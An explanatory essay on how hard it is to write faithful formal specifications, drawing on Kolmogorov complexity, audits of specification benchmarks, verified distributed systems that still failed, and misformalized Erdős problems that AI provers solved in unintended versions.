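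In another of his examples, a company has 100 workers who each build one part of an expensive product that can be launched only once. The launch fails, but even then the worker who built the backup yellow connector can't tell whether he did his job properly, because finding out which parts failed would itself be a large project.

Wentworth's claim about code is a practitioner's judgment, and he offers no measurements for it. Two elementary results help show when it is likely true.

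### How short can a specification be?

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program, in some fixed programming language, that prints x. It measures how much information x contains, regardless of how long the program takes to run. A string of a million zeros has a very low K because a short loop can print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a K close to a million bits, because it has no pattern that would let a much shorter program print it.

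Now let R be a decidable specification, meaning a program that takes any candidate answer and always stops with "accept" or "reject". Suppose that at least one candidate would pass. Then a very simple procedure finds one:

1. Go through all strings in order, starting with the shortest and taking those of equal length alphabetically.
2. Run R on each string.
3. Print the first string that R accepts, and stop.

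As a program, this procedure consists of R and a few lines for the loop. The loop is the same for every R, so

K(first solution) ≤ K(R) + O(1),

where O(1) stands for the fixed length of the loop.

In 1903 the American mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that 2⁶⁷ − 1 equals 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287. According to legend, he spent three years of Sundays finding the factors. But one line is enough to specify a correct answer, "a whole number strictly between 1 and 2⁶⁷ − 1 that divides 2⁶⁷ − 1", and the procedure above would print 193,707,721 after nearly 200 million failed attempts. Cole's mathematics saved him most of those attempts but added no information beyond the one-line description.

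Proofs work the same way. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles completed a proof in the 1990s, more than 350 years after Fermat wrote down the claim, and his paper is over 100 pages long. Let R accept a string if Lean's kernel accepts it as a proof of the theorem. The first such proof in the search order then contains no more information than the statement, the kernel and the loop. No computer could finish that search, so mathematicians needed ingenuity to find a proof.

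Writing a specification can therefore take less computation and ingenuity than doing the task. But if every acceptable answer contains at least L bits of information, the specification must also contain at least L bits, minus the fixed allowance for the loop. This supports Wentworth's claim about code for tasks where every good answer has to be very detailed.

The result holds only for conditions that a program can decide. The condition "a string of a billion bits that no program shorter than half a billion bits can print" fits on one line, although every solution contains at least half a billion bits of information. Producing a solution is easy, because a billion coin tosses will almost certainly give one. There are 2^1,000,000,000 possible results and fewer than 2^500,000,000 programs that short, so only a tiny fraction of the results can fail the condition.

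But as long as Lean proves only true statements, no one can use it to prove that any particular string qualifies. If such a proof existed, a program not much longer than Lean's kernel could search through all strings and proofs and print the first string that had a valid one. That program would be far shorter than half a billion bits, so the string it printed wouldn't qualify. Gregory Chaitin published a general theorem of this kind in the 1970s. The advice that answers should come with proofs therefore has a limit, since this problem has many correct answers but none of them can be proved correct.

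### A slow program as the specification

Programmers can often use the simplest program that does the job, however slow, as the specification. A faster program then counts as correct if it always gives the same results. For example, the schoolbook method for multiplying matrices finds each entry of the product by taking a row of the first matrix and a column of the second, multiplying their entries in pairs, and adding up the results. This takes three nested loops, which a student can check against the textbook definition.

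In 1969 Volker Strassen published a faster method that is much less obvious. If one matrix has rows (a, b) and (c, d) and another has rows (e, f) and (g, h), the top right entry of their product is af + bh. Strassen gets it by adding a(f − h) and (a + b)h, where the ah terms cancel. This still takes two multiplications, but he reuses both products in other entries, so the whole calculation takes seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying the method repeatedly to blocks within larger blocks cuts the number of multiplications for two 1,024-by-1,024 matrices from about 1.07 billion to about 282 million.

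The specification for a verified version of Strassen's program can be just the three loops of the slow program, and doesn't have to describe his idea. Testing can't cover every pair of matrices, so the programmer also supplies a proof that the two programs always agree, and most of that proof is algebra like the cancellation above. In this case the specification is already a correct program, and Strassen's version only makes it faster.

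Many hard problems have a slow program that is easy to write. A commenter on Wentworth's 2024 post gives the example of counting the ways to make a logical formula true. The obvious program tries every setting of the variables and counts the successes. With 100 variables it would take far too long to run, but it is clear what it is meant to compute. The commenter adds that researchers generally believe such counts are hard to verify. This is true when the verifier simply reads a written certificate. An interactive verifier can do better, because the protocol that confirmed the count for "x or y" also confirms other counts of this type.

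A slow program can also specify details its author doesn't care about. Computers usually round the results of arithmetic on fractions, and the schoolbook method and Strassen's method round at different points, so their answers may differ in the last few digits. A specification that required identical output would reject Strassen's program. Someone has to decide how large a difference to allow, which the three loops don't specify.

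### A conjecture, a tax program and a refrigerator

The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem is far shorter than its proof. It uses the concepts of whole number and power, but mathematicians defined those long ago and can reuse the definitions for every theorem. Wei gives a more modest example from AlphaEvolve, a Google system that improves candidate solutions by trial and error. The task is to find the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of side 1. In both cases nearly all the difficulty is in finding the solution, which the people setting the task can leave to someone else or to a machine.

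Tax software is different. Suppose a country takes 10% of income up to 10,000 and 20% of anything above that. An exact specification of the tax on an income x is

0.1 · min(x, 10,000) + 0.2 · max(x − 10,000, 0),

and this formula is also the program. Real tax law adds a great many rates, thresholds, exemptions and deadlines. Any correct program must contain them in some form, and by the inequality above so must any specification. "The program follows the tax code" is a short sentence, but the tax code is written in ordinary language, and turning it into exact rules is a large part of the programmer's job. For work like this, Wentworth's "as-much-or-more" seems about right. A separate specification can still be worth having. If two teams interpret the law independently and compare their results, they will find many of each other's mistakes, just as independent kernels do for Lean. But they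 will also have done much of the work twice.

A good refrigerator is the hardest of the three to specify, though it's easy to give an example of one. Wentworth asks which refrigerator would be best for him according to his long-term values. He says he has no idea how to write a test for this, even one that could consult a perfect simulation of him, because neither what he says he wants nor what he chooses is the same as what he values in the long run. If an AI system gave him a proof that one refrigerator was best, he couldn't tell whether the proof rested on the right assumptions about his values. The commenter who raised the counting problem replied that choosing a refrigerator isn't a hard computational problem, because it isn't a computational problem until somebody states it as one. Given a function that scored refrigerators, you could easily score them all and buy the best.

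Yet people do buy refrigerators they are happy with, and a model number of a few characters is enough to identify one. This is consistent with the inequality, which sets a minimum length for a specification relative to its first solution but no maximum. It also explains how Leike and Wentworth can draw opposite lessons from a smartphone and a refrigerator. Leike compares choosing a product with building it, and choosing is plainly easier. Wentworth asks for a statement of what makes the choice right, which can be harder than choosing or building.

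Wentworth also doubts that people choose well. He expects that most things in his house have flaws he failed to notice and would have paid to avoid. He mentions sitting at a desk until his neck hurts and only then working out that the screen is at a bad angle. One reply was that unnoticed flaws count against the slogan only if making a better product would be easier than noticing them. That is a fair defence of "easier", but it doesn't help anyone who has to define "good refrigerator" in a formal language.

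Sending unclear answers back doesn't solve this problem either. To check that a program halts, the easy condition is that it has no loops, which is too strict, so any program that passes is safe to accept. The easy conditions for a refrigerator are that it fits the kitchen, keeps food below five degrees and doesn't make much noise, but a bad refrigerator can meet all of these. A longer list is still too permissive unless it covers every flaw that would matter, including those the buyer hasn't thought of.

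### Is there a general answer?

Two claims from the debate hold very widely. A decidable specification contains at least as much information as its first solution, and for a fixed question, checking never has to take more work than solving. Neither claim establishes whether stating a task is as hard as doing it, which depends on why the task is hard. If the hard part is searching, as with a conjecture, a short statement can specify a task that takes an enormous amount of work. If the hard part is getting many details right, the statement needs the same details. And if people can't yet say what they want, they may recognise a success long before they can define one.

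How hard it is to say what counts as correct, compared with doing the work, varies even within a single field. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Joe Carlsmith argues that some types of alignment research are easier to evaluate than others. He is most optimistic about automating the types that people can evaluate with experiments, formal methods, or both.

A single product can combine all three cases, as an app that fills in tax returns might. Its rules for calculating the tax are about as long in a specification as in code. It might also search for the deductions that give the lowest legal tax. Once the rules are in place, that goal takes only a sentence to specify, although the search may be difficult. The app's questions also have to be clear to a tired person, which nobody knows how to specify exactly. A proof could cover the calculation and the search, but the developers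 would still have to watch people use the app.

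## How can a formal specification be wrong?

A formal specification can be wrong even when it fits on one line. Suppose an income tax is 10% on the first 10,000 and 20% on the rest. If the programmer writing the specification forgets to subtract 10,000 before applying the 20% rate, the specified tax on an income of 12,000 is 3,400 instead of 1,400. A program that charges 3,400 will then pass the verifier with a valid proof, and a program that charges the right amount will fail.

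Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, define a faithful specification by comparing two sets of input–output pairs:

- W, for "wanted", contains every pair (x, y) in which x is a valid input and y is an output that the person who set the task would accept for x.
- S, for "specified", contains every pair that the formal specification accepts.

A specification is faithful if S = W, too permissive if S contains a pair that is not in W, and too strict if W contains a pair that is not in S. It can be both too permissive and too strict, like the faulty tax formula, which accepts 3,400 and rejects 1,400.

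Researchers often describe specifications as "sound" or "complete", but some give the two terms opposite meanings. Agarwal and colleagues call a specification sound if it accepts nothing unwanted and complete if it accepts everything wanted. In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) calls it sound if it rejects nothing correct and complete if it rejects what is incorrect. The terms "too permissive" and "too strict" avoid this confusion.

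A software specification usually has a precondition, which defines the valid inputs, and a postcondition, which defines the acceptable outputs for each valid input. Either can be too strict or too permissive.

### Four faulty descriptions of a search

Agarwal and colleagues illustrate all four possibilities with one small task. Given a sorted list of whole numbers and a number k, the program must return the leftmost position of k, counting from zero, or −1 if k does not occur. Each row of this table describes a faulty specification and a test case that exposes it.

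| Fault | What the specification requires | Test case | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precondition too strict | Each number is larger than the one before | List 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 | It rejects a valid list because a number repeats |
| Precondition too permissive | The list has the stated length | List 3, 2, 3 | It accepts an unsorted list |
| Postcondition too strict | The answer is a position that holds k | List 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 with k = 24, answer −1 | It rejects the right answer |
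| Postcondition too permissive | The answer is a position that holds k, or −1 if there is none | List 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 with k = 20, answer 3 | It accepts position 3, though the leftmost 20 is at position 1 |

The postcondition that leaves out −1 also accepts no output when k is 24, so no program can satisfy it. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) calls such a specification infeasible. It calls a specification vacuous if no input meets its precondition. Every program satisfies a vacuous specification, because there is no input on which the program could fail.

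### Two specifications that look right

A wrong specification is harder to spot when the request itself is ambiguous. *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* (Lahiri, 2024) gives the example "given a list of integers, remove duplicates". For the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, one person might expect 1, 2, 3, 4, with a single copy of each number, while another might expect 1, 3, 4, with every repeated number removed. Lahiri reports that when GPT-4 wrote a specification for a task of this kind, it chose the first reading, but the task's author had meant the second. Each reading gives a reasonable specification, but a specification for one is both too strict and too permissive for the other.

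To show how a formal postcondition removes ambiguity, Lahiri offers one meant to select 1, 3, 4. Every number in the result must occur exactly once in the original list, and every number that occurs exactly once in the original list must be in the result. This rules out 1, 2, 3, 4, but the postcondition is still too permissive. It accepts 1, 1, 3, 4, because neither condition limits how often a number may appear in the result.

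Lahiri's other example is a task to find the elements that two arrays have in common. GPT-4 wrote a specification in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and it required two things:

- If a number is in the result, it is in both arrays.
- No number appears twice in the result.

Researchers reviewed this specification by hand and labelled it "strong", their highest grade. For the arrays [3, 4, 5, 6] and [5, 7, 4, 10], the result should contain 4 and 5. But a result containing only 4 also meets both conditions. An empty list meets them for every pair of arrays, so a program that always returns one would pass. Replacing "if" with "if and only if" in the first condition fixes the specification. In Dafny, this means changing the arrow `==>` to `<==>`.

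Other specifications in the same collection were labeled too generously. One was for a program that finds the largest difference between any two numbers in a list. The specification required only that no difference exceed the answer, so for the list 1, 5, 9 it would accept 1,000 as well as the correct answer, 8.

Silva and colleagues later rechecked the labels in this collection. They call a specification strong if it allows exactly one output for each valid input, and weak if it allows more than one for some input. Their results differed from the human labels for 20 of 218 programs, and in 19 of those cases reviewers had labelled a weak specification strong. Some of the 19 may not be mistakes, because some tasks have several right answers. The repaired specification for common elements, for example, allows 4 and 5 in either order. A strong specification can also be wrong, such as one for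 the greatest common divisor that requires the answer to always be 1.

*Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) compared the human-written Lean specifications in CLEVER, a set of 161 programming tasks, with the tasks they were meant to express. The audit, which used AI agents, found arguable errors in 80 of the 161. The CLEVER team reviewed and accepted every finding. For 13 more tasks, the English description allowed a sensible reading that differed from the official specification. The tasks were small and self-contained, and their specifications had been written specifically for testing verified code.

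### Which errors stay hidden

A postcondition that is too permissive lets incorrect programs pass, and the verifier's report looks the same as it would for a correct program. This mistake is harder to notice than a postcondition that is too strict, which makes correct programs fail and gives someone a reason to find out why. One specification that Silva and colleagues examined was for a program that counts how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too long. The specification required only that the answer not be negative. If the only rung is at height 463 and steps may be no longer than 1, the right answer is 462, but a program that always returns 0 also satisfies the specification, with a proof that Dafny accepts.

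A strict postcondition can even be harmless, as in Paul Christiano's advice to send unclear answers back.

A precondition, by contrast, is dangerous when it is too strong. Suppose the precondition for the search wrongly requires each number to be larger than the one before. Then k can occur only once, so a program may stop at any position that holds k and still have a valid proof. Given the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 and k = 20, such a program might look in the middle first and return position 2, when the right answer is 1. The proof doesn't cover that list because the list violates the precondition. Verus would expose the error if another verified program tried to pass in a list with repeats, but an unverified program could do so without any warning.

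A precondition that is too permissive prevents good programs from passing verification. Agarwal and colleagues present a correct binary search and its proof. Searching for k = 2 in the unsorted list 3, 2, 3, the program would find a 2 at position 1 and move left to look for an earlier one. It would then find a 3 at position 0 and return −1, although the list contains a 2. The proof would therefore fail if the precondition allowed unsorted lists, and the programmer would have to correct the precondition or write a slower program that reads the list from the left.

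Errors that obstruct good programs do get noticed in practice. For *Vero*, a test of AI agents on whole software projects, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) reviewed every specification by hand. They also let the agents submit formal proofs that a specification was impossible to satisfy or that the official code was wrong, and these proofs uncovered several errors that the reviewers had missed. *KVerus* (2026), on a system that generates proofs for Rust programs, describes a specification that lacked two necessary conditions. Failed proof attempts exposed the omission, and a human expert added the conditions.

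This doesn't always happen, because a failed proof can also mean that the program is wrong or that the prover isn't good enough. Ye and colleagues added their procedure so that people wouldn't blame the agents for errors in the specifications. *After Cheap Discovery* (2026), an article on software security, points out that an organisation whose code fails a proof can repair the code or weaken the specification until the proof goes through. Weakening the specification is tempting, but it can replace a visible error with a hidden one, so the article recommends reviewing changes to a specification as carefully as changes to code.

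### Where the errors come from

Many errors are slips in translation, where someone understands the task but writes a formula that doesn't match it. The one-way arrow in the specification for common elements is one example. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex made another when Agarwal and colleagues gave it a task about pairs of numbers with no common divisor larger than 1. Its specification required only that the two numbers not both be even, so 3 and 6 were accepted. People make simpler slips too, as in the collection Lahiri studied, where someone had copied the cube of 5 into a test case as 25 instead of 125. A careful reader can find slips like these by comparing the formula with the task.

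Comparing the specification with the task description won't reveal a requirement that the description leaves out. Brooker observes in *On the success of 'natural language programming'* that almost all programs begin as requests in ordinary language, which are often vague and incomplete. This usually works because engineers know what similar customers have needed and ask questions, such as whether "daily average" means the mean or the median, or whether the data should survive if a machine fails. A verifier uses the formal specification as written and has no way to clarify what the customer needs.

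Some unvoiced requirements don't fit the definition of W, which covers only inputs and outputs. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) gives the example of an encryption program that always computes the right result but takes slightly longer for some secret keys than for others. An attacker who measures the time can learn something about the key. To rule this out, whoever writes the specification would have to think of treating running time as part of the output.

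A specification can also accurately state a mistaken intention. *After Cheap Discovery* gives the example of a misplaced trust boundary, which separates the parts of a system whose messages a program accepts without checking from the parts whose messages it checks. Suppose a company decides that its programs may trust every computer in the office. Engineers could specify this rule exactly and prove that the software follows it, but an intruder who took over one office computer could then send commands that the others would accept. The specification matches what the company wanted (S equals W), so comparing the two would not reveal the fault. Someone has to work out what the rule allows and explain to the company why it wouldn't want that.

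### When verified systems failed

In 2017, engineers had only recently begun to prove the correctness of whole distributed systems, in which several computers share a job and keep working when one crashes. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. They spent more than eight months looking for errors in the protocols, the rules by which the computers coordinate, and found none. Users of four unverified systems had reported 12 protocol bugs in one year, so the proofs seem to have prevented such bugs in the prototypes.

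Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs outside the proved parts of the systems they studied. Two were in specifications, three in verification tools, and eleven in the unverified code that connected the proved parts to the network and the disk.

The most instructive of the specification bugs was in IronFleet, whose specification didn't require servers to recognise repeated requests. A client that gets no reply has to send its request again, since the original may have been lost. If the original did arrive and the server doesn't recognise the repeat, a request to add one to a counter will add two. IronFleet's servers did recognise repeats, but when Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of code to disable this check, the program still passed verification.

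IronFleet's developers confirmed the facts but did not accept that this was a bug. They said they had known about the omission, and that linearizability, the property they had set out to prove, did not as they understood it include handling each request exactly once. They added a comment to the code saying so. Fonseca and colleagues replied that applications generally expect such a system to handle each request once, and would give wrong results if it didn't. Since both groups agreed about what the specification accepted, their dispute was over what it should accept, which no proof could settle. A programmer who didn't know about the disagreement could have built a faulty application on IronFleet.

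IronFleet itself worked correctly in this respect. The bugs in the connecting code did more damage, because there the proofs relied on false assumptions about the outside world. No one found a mistake in the proofs of Chapar or Verdi, but both systems had such bugs. Chapar's proof assumed a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates by a method that can deliver the same message twice. An old update arriving a second time could overwrite a newer one, so a user might see the reply to a message but not the message. Verdi was meant to keep its data safe through crashes, but when it saved a new copy, it erased the old one before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash between the two steps would lose data.

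The 2026 blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break a verified version of zlib, a widely used data-compression library, by feeding it many unusual inputs. The attempt exposed a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that compiled Lean programs depend on.

Fonseca and colleagues explain why verification helps even when people make mistakes. A fault can get through in a proved part of a system only if the programmers make an error in the code and another in the specification or the verifier that happens to hide the first. This is much less likely than a single error, as long as the two errors are independent.

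That independence is weaker when one AI system writes both the code and the specification. Philipp had AI agents write a large collection of security software, with specifications that the agents drafted and a person reviewed. The verifier confirmed all 49,280 proof obligations, the separate claims it had to check. Yet in the code for SSH, a standard for secure remote logins, an agent had swapped two of the values used to compute the encryption keys. The specification for that code ruled out crashes and similar faults but did not cover how to compute the keys. In a program for FrodoKEM, a newer encryption method, an agent had written a step that was correct only for the smallest standard key size. That program also passed all its proofs, as well as the official tests for the smallest size. Philipp found the FrodoKEM error with the official tests for the larger sizes, and the SSH error when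 the program had to exchange encrypted messages with OpenSSH, which other people had written.

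## How often do formal statements of mathematical problems miss their meaning?

Philipp found the two encryption errors because other people had published tests and a program to compare with, but an open mathematical problem comes with neither. In most other ways, mathematics is the easiest field in which to write a faithful specification. Its terms have exact definitions, most problems fit in a sentence or two, and nobody has to account for disk failures or user behavior. If formal statements often go wrong even in mathematics, they will probably go wrong more often elsewhere.

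The best evidence comes from Formal Conjectures, the library that supplied most of the statements for FrontierMath Erdős. According to *Formal Conjectures* (Firsching, Lezeau and colleagues, 2026), the library contains 7,559 Lean statements, of which 1,642 are open problems, 2,923 are solved problems, and 2,994 are supporting statements, such as simple facts that test a definition. Contributors have recorded and corrected 291 misformalizations, meaning formal statements that do not match the intended mathematical problem.

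### Three levels of error

Firsching and colleagues sort these mistakes by how much the person who wrote the Lean code is at fault. At the translation level, the written problem is accurate and explicit, but that person formalized it incorrectly. At the underspecified level, the written problem is accurate but leaves out details. At the source level, the written problem isn't what its author meant.

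| Level | Type | Typical fault | Corrected | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Syntactic | Missing brackets change how Lean reads a formula | 9 | 3% |
| Translation | Semantic | A Lean type or operation behaves in an unexpected way | 103 | 35% |
| Translation | Misrepresentation | A condition is missing, or "for every" stands where "there is" should | 140 | 48% |
| Underspecified | Implicit convention | The text omits a condition that experts take for granted | 23 | 8% |
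| Source | Reporting | The problem changed as people repeated it in print | 15 | 5% |
| Source | Mathematical | The original text contains a real error | 1 | 0.3% |

One of the semantic errors was in a definition of polynomials whose coefficients are all odd, such as x² + 3x + 5. The first version required the coefficient of every power of x to be odd. But in Lean a polynomial has a coefficient for every power, and those above its degree are 0, which is even. No polynomial could meet the definition, so any claim about all such polynomials would have been trivially true. The corrected version requires odd coefficients only for powers up to the degree.

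The first Lean version of a problem from a list by the mathematician Ben Green left out an implicit convention. Green asked about two sets of whole numbers between 1 and N, each with at least N^0.49 members. If every member of one set is added to every member of the other, must at least one of the sums be composite, meaning that it has a divisor other than 1 and itself? Green meant the question for large N, as a number theorist would assume, but the Lean version covered every N from 1 upwards. When N is 1, both sets can consist of the number 1 alone, so the only sum is 2, which is prime, and the answer is no. The corrected statement is restricted to large N.

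The single mathematical error was in Erdős Problem 728. Given positive constants ε and C, the problem is to find whole numbers a, b and n such that a!b! divides n!(a + b − n)!, where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. Both a and b must be larger than εn, and a + b must be larger than n + C log n. If ε is less than 1 and n is large, setting a and b equal to n is a trivial solution, because both products are then n! · n!. The corrected statement is restricted to small ε and adds an upper limit on a + b, just above the lower one, which excludes this solution.

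In January 2026, AI systems produced a formal proof that resolved Erdős Problem 728. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) reports that an earlier proof had settled one version of the problem, but that it was unclear whether this was the intended version.

Translation errors make up 252 of the 291 corrections, or 87%. This is encouraging, because someone who knows Lean can find them by carefully comparing the code with the text. But that comparison can't reveal an error that the code copied from the text, and the table counts only the errors that people found, so source errors are probably more common than it suggests. Some source errors never reached the library, because Bloom had already worked out the most sensible version of each problem that Erdős stated unclearly when he put it on his website (Quanta Magazine, 2026).

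### One statement in seven

The 291 corrections amount to about one for every 26 statements, but they don't give an error rate, since nobody knows how many errors remain. For that, Firsching and colleagues audited a sample. They had drawn 100 statements at random from those not marked as open problems and frozen them as a test for AI provers. Combining later corrections with further checks by people and language models, they found that 14 of the 100 were unfaithful:

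- Seven differ slightly from the intended problem but are still valid problems, at least as hard as the original.
- Four can't be proved as written.
- Three are weaker than the intended claim, so a model could get credit for proving too little. At most two of these have a trivial shortcut.

The four unprovable statements are too strict, since they reject every correct solution, and the three weakened ones are too permissive. These errors matter little for comparing AI provers, because the best possible score only falls from 100 to 96 and at most three successes are undeserved. They matter more to someone relying on a proof of one of the weakened statements, because the proof would be valid but the original claim might still be false.

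Firsching and colleagues call 14% a lower bound. With a sample of 100, the margin of error alone runs from about 9% to 22%. Only half the sample is research problems, so it also isn't typical of research mathematics. The rest are tests, textbook exercises and basic facts about definitions, and contributors have already proved most statements of those kinds. If all 14 errors were among the 50 research problems, their error rate would be 28%. Open problems may have an even higher rate, since nobody has a proof to compare the statement with, though they also attract more attention.

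Even 28% would be well below the rate in CLEVER, the collection of small programming tasks, where an audit found arguable errors in half of the specifications. The two audits used different standards, so the comparison is rough, but it fits the expectation that mathematics is the easier case.

### How contributors look for errors

A new statement first goes to a reviewer who knows both Lean and the relevant mathematics. The questions that come up can be very basic. In September 2025, a contributor was formalizing a problem about intervals of whole numbers, which suggests that a claim about two intervals may also hold for "any k intervals". In the project's forum thread *Erdős Problem 288* (Rao, 2025), he asked whether this meant some k or every k. The English wording allows both readings, but he had to choose one to write the statement in Lean. Someone replied that he was nervous about the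 case of a single interval.

Contributors also write test lemmas, small facts that should hold if a definition is right, and prove them in Lean. A suitable test for the polynomials with odd coefficients would be that x + 1 is one of them. Anyone who tried to prove this from the faulty definition would have failed and looked for the reason. The library has 2,144 tests, and contributors have proved 98% of them in the library. Like software tests, these lemmas cover only the cases somebody thought of.

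Finally, the project regularly runs AI provers on the statements. One of these is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system trained to prove theorems in Lean. The provers try both to prove and to disprove each statement, and people inspect the successful attempts. Firsching and colleagues report that these inspections mainly turn up misformalizations.

This makes sense because a mistake often makes a hard problem trivial. Suppose that 10 of 100 open problems have a faulty statement, and that a prover can settle eight of those but only two of the 90 sound ones. Then 80% of its successes would involve faulty statements, even though only 10% of all the statements are faulty. The project therefore rechecks a statement's meaning whenever someone claims to have solved an open problem.

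Trivial solutions to Erdős Problem 918 exposed an omission in its wording. The problem asks about a huge infinite graph whose smaller parts need far fewer colours than the whole. A 1968 paper says that certain parts must need at most a countable infinity of colours, but a 1969 paper omits "at most". If those parts must need exactly that many, no such graph exists, because one can choose a part with no connections, which needs only one colour. People commenting on Bloom's website found a trivial solution of this kind. AlphaProof found another for a stricter definition of "part", which keeps all the connections between the chosen points. No one clarified the wording until both solutions had been found.

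A prover won't expose a faulty statement that is still hard, like the seven in the audit that were at least as difficult as the intended problems. It can also fail to disprove a statement that is wrong. Firsching and colleagues ran AlphaProof on the 100 audited statements ten times at each of two levels of computing power, and it disproved none, even though four can't be proved. A prover's failure to prove or disprove a statement is therefore weak evidence that the statement is right.

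### The two versions of Problem 124

At the end of November 2025, news spread that Aristotle, a proving system from the company Harmonic, had solved Erdős Problem 124 by itself. The mathematician Boris Alexeev had given it a formal statement from Formal Conjectures.

The problem starts with some bases d, all at least 3, for which the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1. The bases 3, 4 and 7 just qualify, since 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. For each base, you may use one number whose digits in that base are all 0 or 1, that is, a sum of different powers of the base. The question is whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of such numbers. For example, 20 is 13 + 7, where 13 is 111 in base 3 (9 + 3 + 1) and 7 is 10 in base 7.

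The answer is yes, and the proof is short:

1. Let x be any power of one of the bases, other than 1.
2. For each base d, the powers of d that are smaller than x add up to at least (x − 1)/(d − 1).
3. The fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1, so all the smaller powers together come to at least x − 1.

Each power is therefore at most 1 more than the sum of all the smaller powers. By Brown's criterion, this means that every positive whole number can be written as a sum of these powers, using each at most once.

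This argument needs the coins worth 1, which are the zeroth powers of the bases. In a 1996 paper, Burr, Erdős, Graham and Li asked a harder question that excludes the smallest powers. If you remove just the 1s, the total in step 3 can fall short of x − 1 by as much as the number of bases, and the argument fails. The bases must also have no common factor, since if they were all even, every sum would be even.

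On the Lean community's forum, in the thread *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard asked for someone who knew the Erdős problems to confirm the statement "before everyone goes crazy". Bloom replied that the proof was correct and that Erdős had asked this question, in two little-known problem collections from 1997. But it was the easier of two versions, and the solution appeared to have no bearing on the harder one, in the 1996 paper. Bloom thought that Erdős, who died in 1996, might have meant the harder version both times and miswritten it. Mindplex's *Harmonic's AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes Terence Tao as similarly saying that Erdős had left out a key hypothesis. As weak evidence against this, Bloom noted that the 1996 paper doesn't point out the easy solution, so its authors may have overlooked it.

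Alexeev claimed only that the Lean code was "a faithful formalization of (a strengthening of) the conjecture stated on this page", meaning the page on Bloom's website. That can be true even if the page doesn't give the question Erdős had in mind. Aristotle had solved a different version of Problem 124 from the one the 1996 paper posed.

Firsching and colleagues mention another, smaller fault. The library's statement at first contained an extra assumption that nobody had intended. This made the theorem weaker, but Aristotle's proof didn't use the assumption, so the theorem also holds without it. The library has since split the problem in two. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124*, the documentation page for the new statements, credits Alexeev and Aristotle with the first and lists the second, which has the conditions from 1996, only as a conjecture.

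Someone comparing the Lean code with the website could have found the extra assumption, but they would have had to know the 1996 paper to notice that there were two versions.

Alexeev had already run into a faulty statement a month earlier. He and Dustin Mixon had found a counterexample to Erdős Problem 707 and had ChatGPT write a formal proof thousands of lines long. They didn't know Lean, so it was convenient that Formal Conjectures already had a statement of the problem. But that statement was "incorrect for a subtle reason", they wrote in their paper, which is quoted in the forum thread *Erdos 707* (Xu, 2025). It allowed a modulus of 0, which brought infinite sets into a question about finite ones.

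### A problem that changed when people formalized it

Sometimes trying to write a formal statement shows that the original question needs more work. Erdős Problem 978 concerns a polynomial f of degree k that has whole-number coefficients and does not factor into simpler polynomials. The question was whether f(n) is "(k − 2)-power-free" for infinitely many n, meaning that f(n) is not divisible by p^(k−2) for any prime p. Several attempts to state this in Lean showed that the question needed further conditions.

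If k is 3, for instance, no prime may divide f(n), so f(n) must be 1 or −1. A cubic polynomial takes those values for at most six n, so the answer is trivially no. The revised question therefore requires k to be greater than 3.

Another condition rules out polynomials like

f(n) = n(n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3)(n + 4) + 8,

which has degree 5. The product of five consecutive whole numbers is always a multiple of 120, and so of 8, which means that f(n) is a multiple of 8 too. Since 8 is 2³, f(n) is never 3-power-free. To exclude such cases, the revised question requires that for every prime p there is some n for which p^(k−2) does not divide f(n).

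Firsching and colleagues explain that mathematicians often exclude trivial cases without saying so, but a formal statement must exclude them explicitly. Agarwal and colleagues define a faithful specification by comparing what someone specified with what someone wanted, and they treat what was wanted as already settled. But for Problem 978, people worked out part of what they wanted while writing the specification, and the question on the website is now better.

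### Nine proofs, seven problems

In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) ran a strong prover, AlphaProof Nexus, on all 353 statements of Erdős problems then in the Formal Conjectures library. The system combines language models that write and revise Lean proofs with AlphaProof, which fills in missing steps. It resolved nine of the problems, at a cost of a few hundred dollars each, and after each success experts on the team checked that the Lean statement matched the original conjecture.

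Adamczewski and Bloom count seven problems behind the nine resolved statements, because the library often has several statements for one problem. They consider four of the seven unambiguously resolved: 26, 125, 152 and 846. For Problem 26, the system disproved a weaker variant due to the mathematician Tenenbaum. This also settles Erdős's question. Of the remaining three problems, the system settled two of the three parts of Problem 12. For Problem 138, it proved only a variant, though one that Erdős had also posed. Problem 741 is the one whose answer depends on the meaning of "density".

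The word "density" also caused trouble in Problem 125. The system first found a proof that took it to mean natural density, the value that the share of whole numbers up to N belonging to a set approaches as N grows. For some sets the share doesn't approach any single value, so a proof could show that a set has no positive natural density without showing that it is sparse. After seeing the proof, people changed the wording to "lower density", the lowest level to which the share keeps returning however large N gets. The system then proved that the lower density is zero, which settled the revised question too.

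The same thing happened with another problem on Green's list, number 57, which asks whether two families of functions are the same. AlphaProof Nexus solved it for real-valued functions. Green then told the team that he had meant complex-valued ones. The system couldn't immediately prove anything about that version, but a numerical search suggested a counterexample, and the system proved that it was one.

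People corrected all of these statements, and the corrected problems are clearer than the originals. But Green or another specialist had to explain what a problem was supposed to mean, and often nobody asked until a machine had proved something else. Erdős problems are also unusually well supported, with a curator, a busy forum and many readers who care about the answers.

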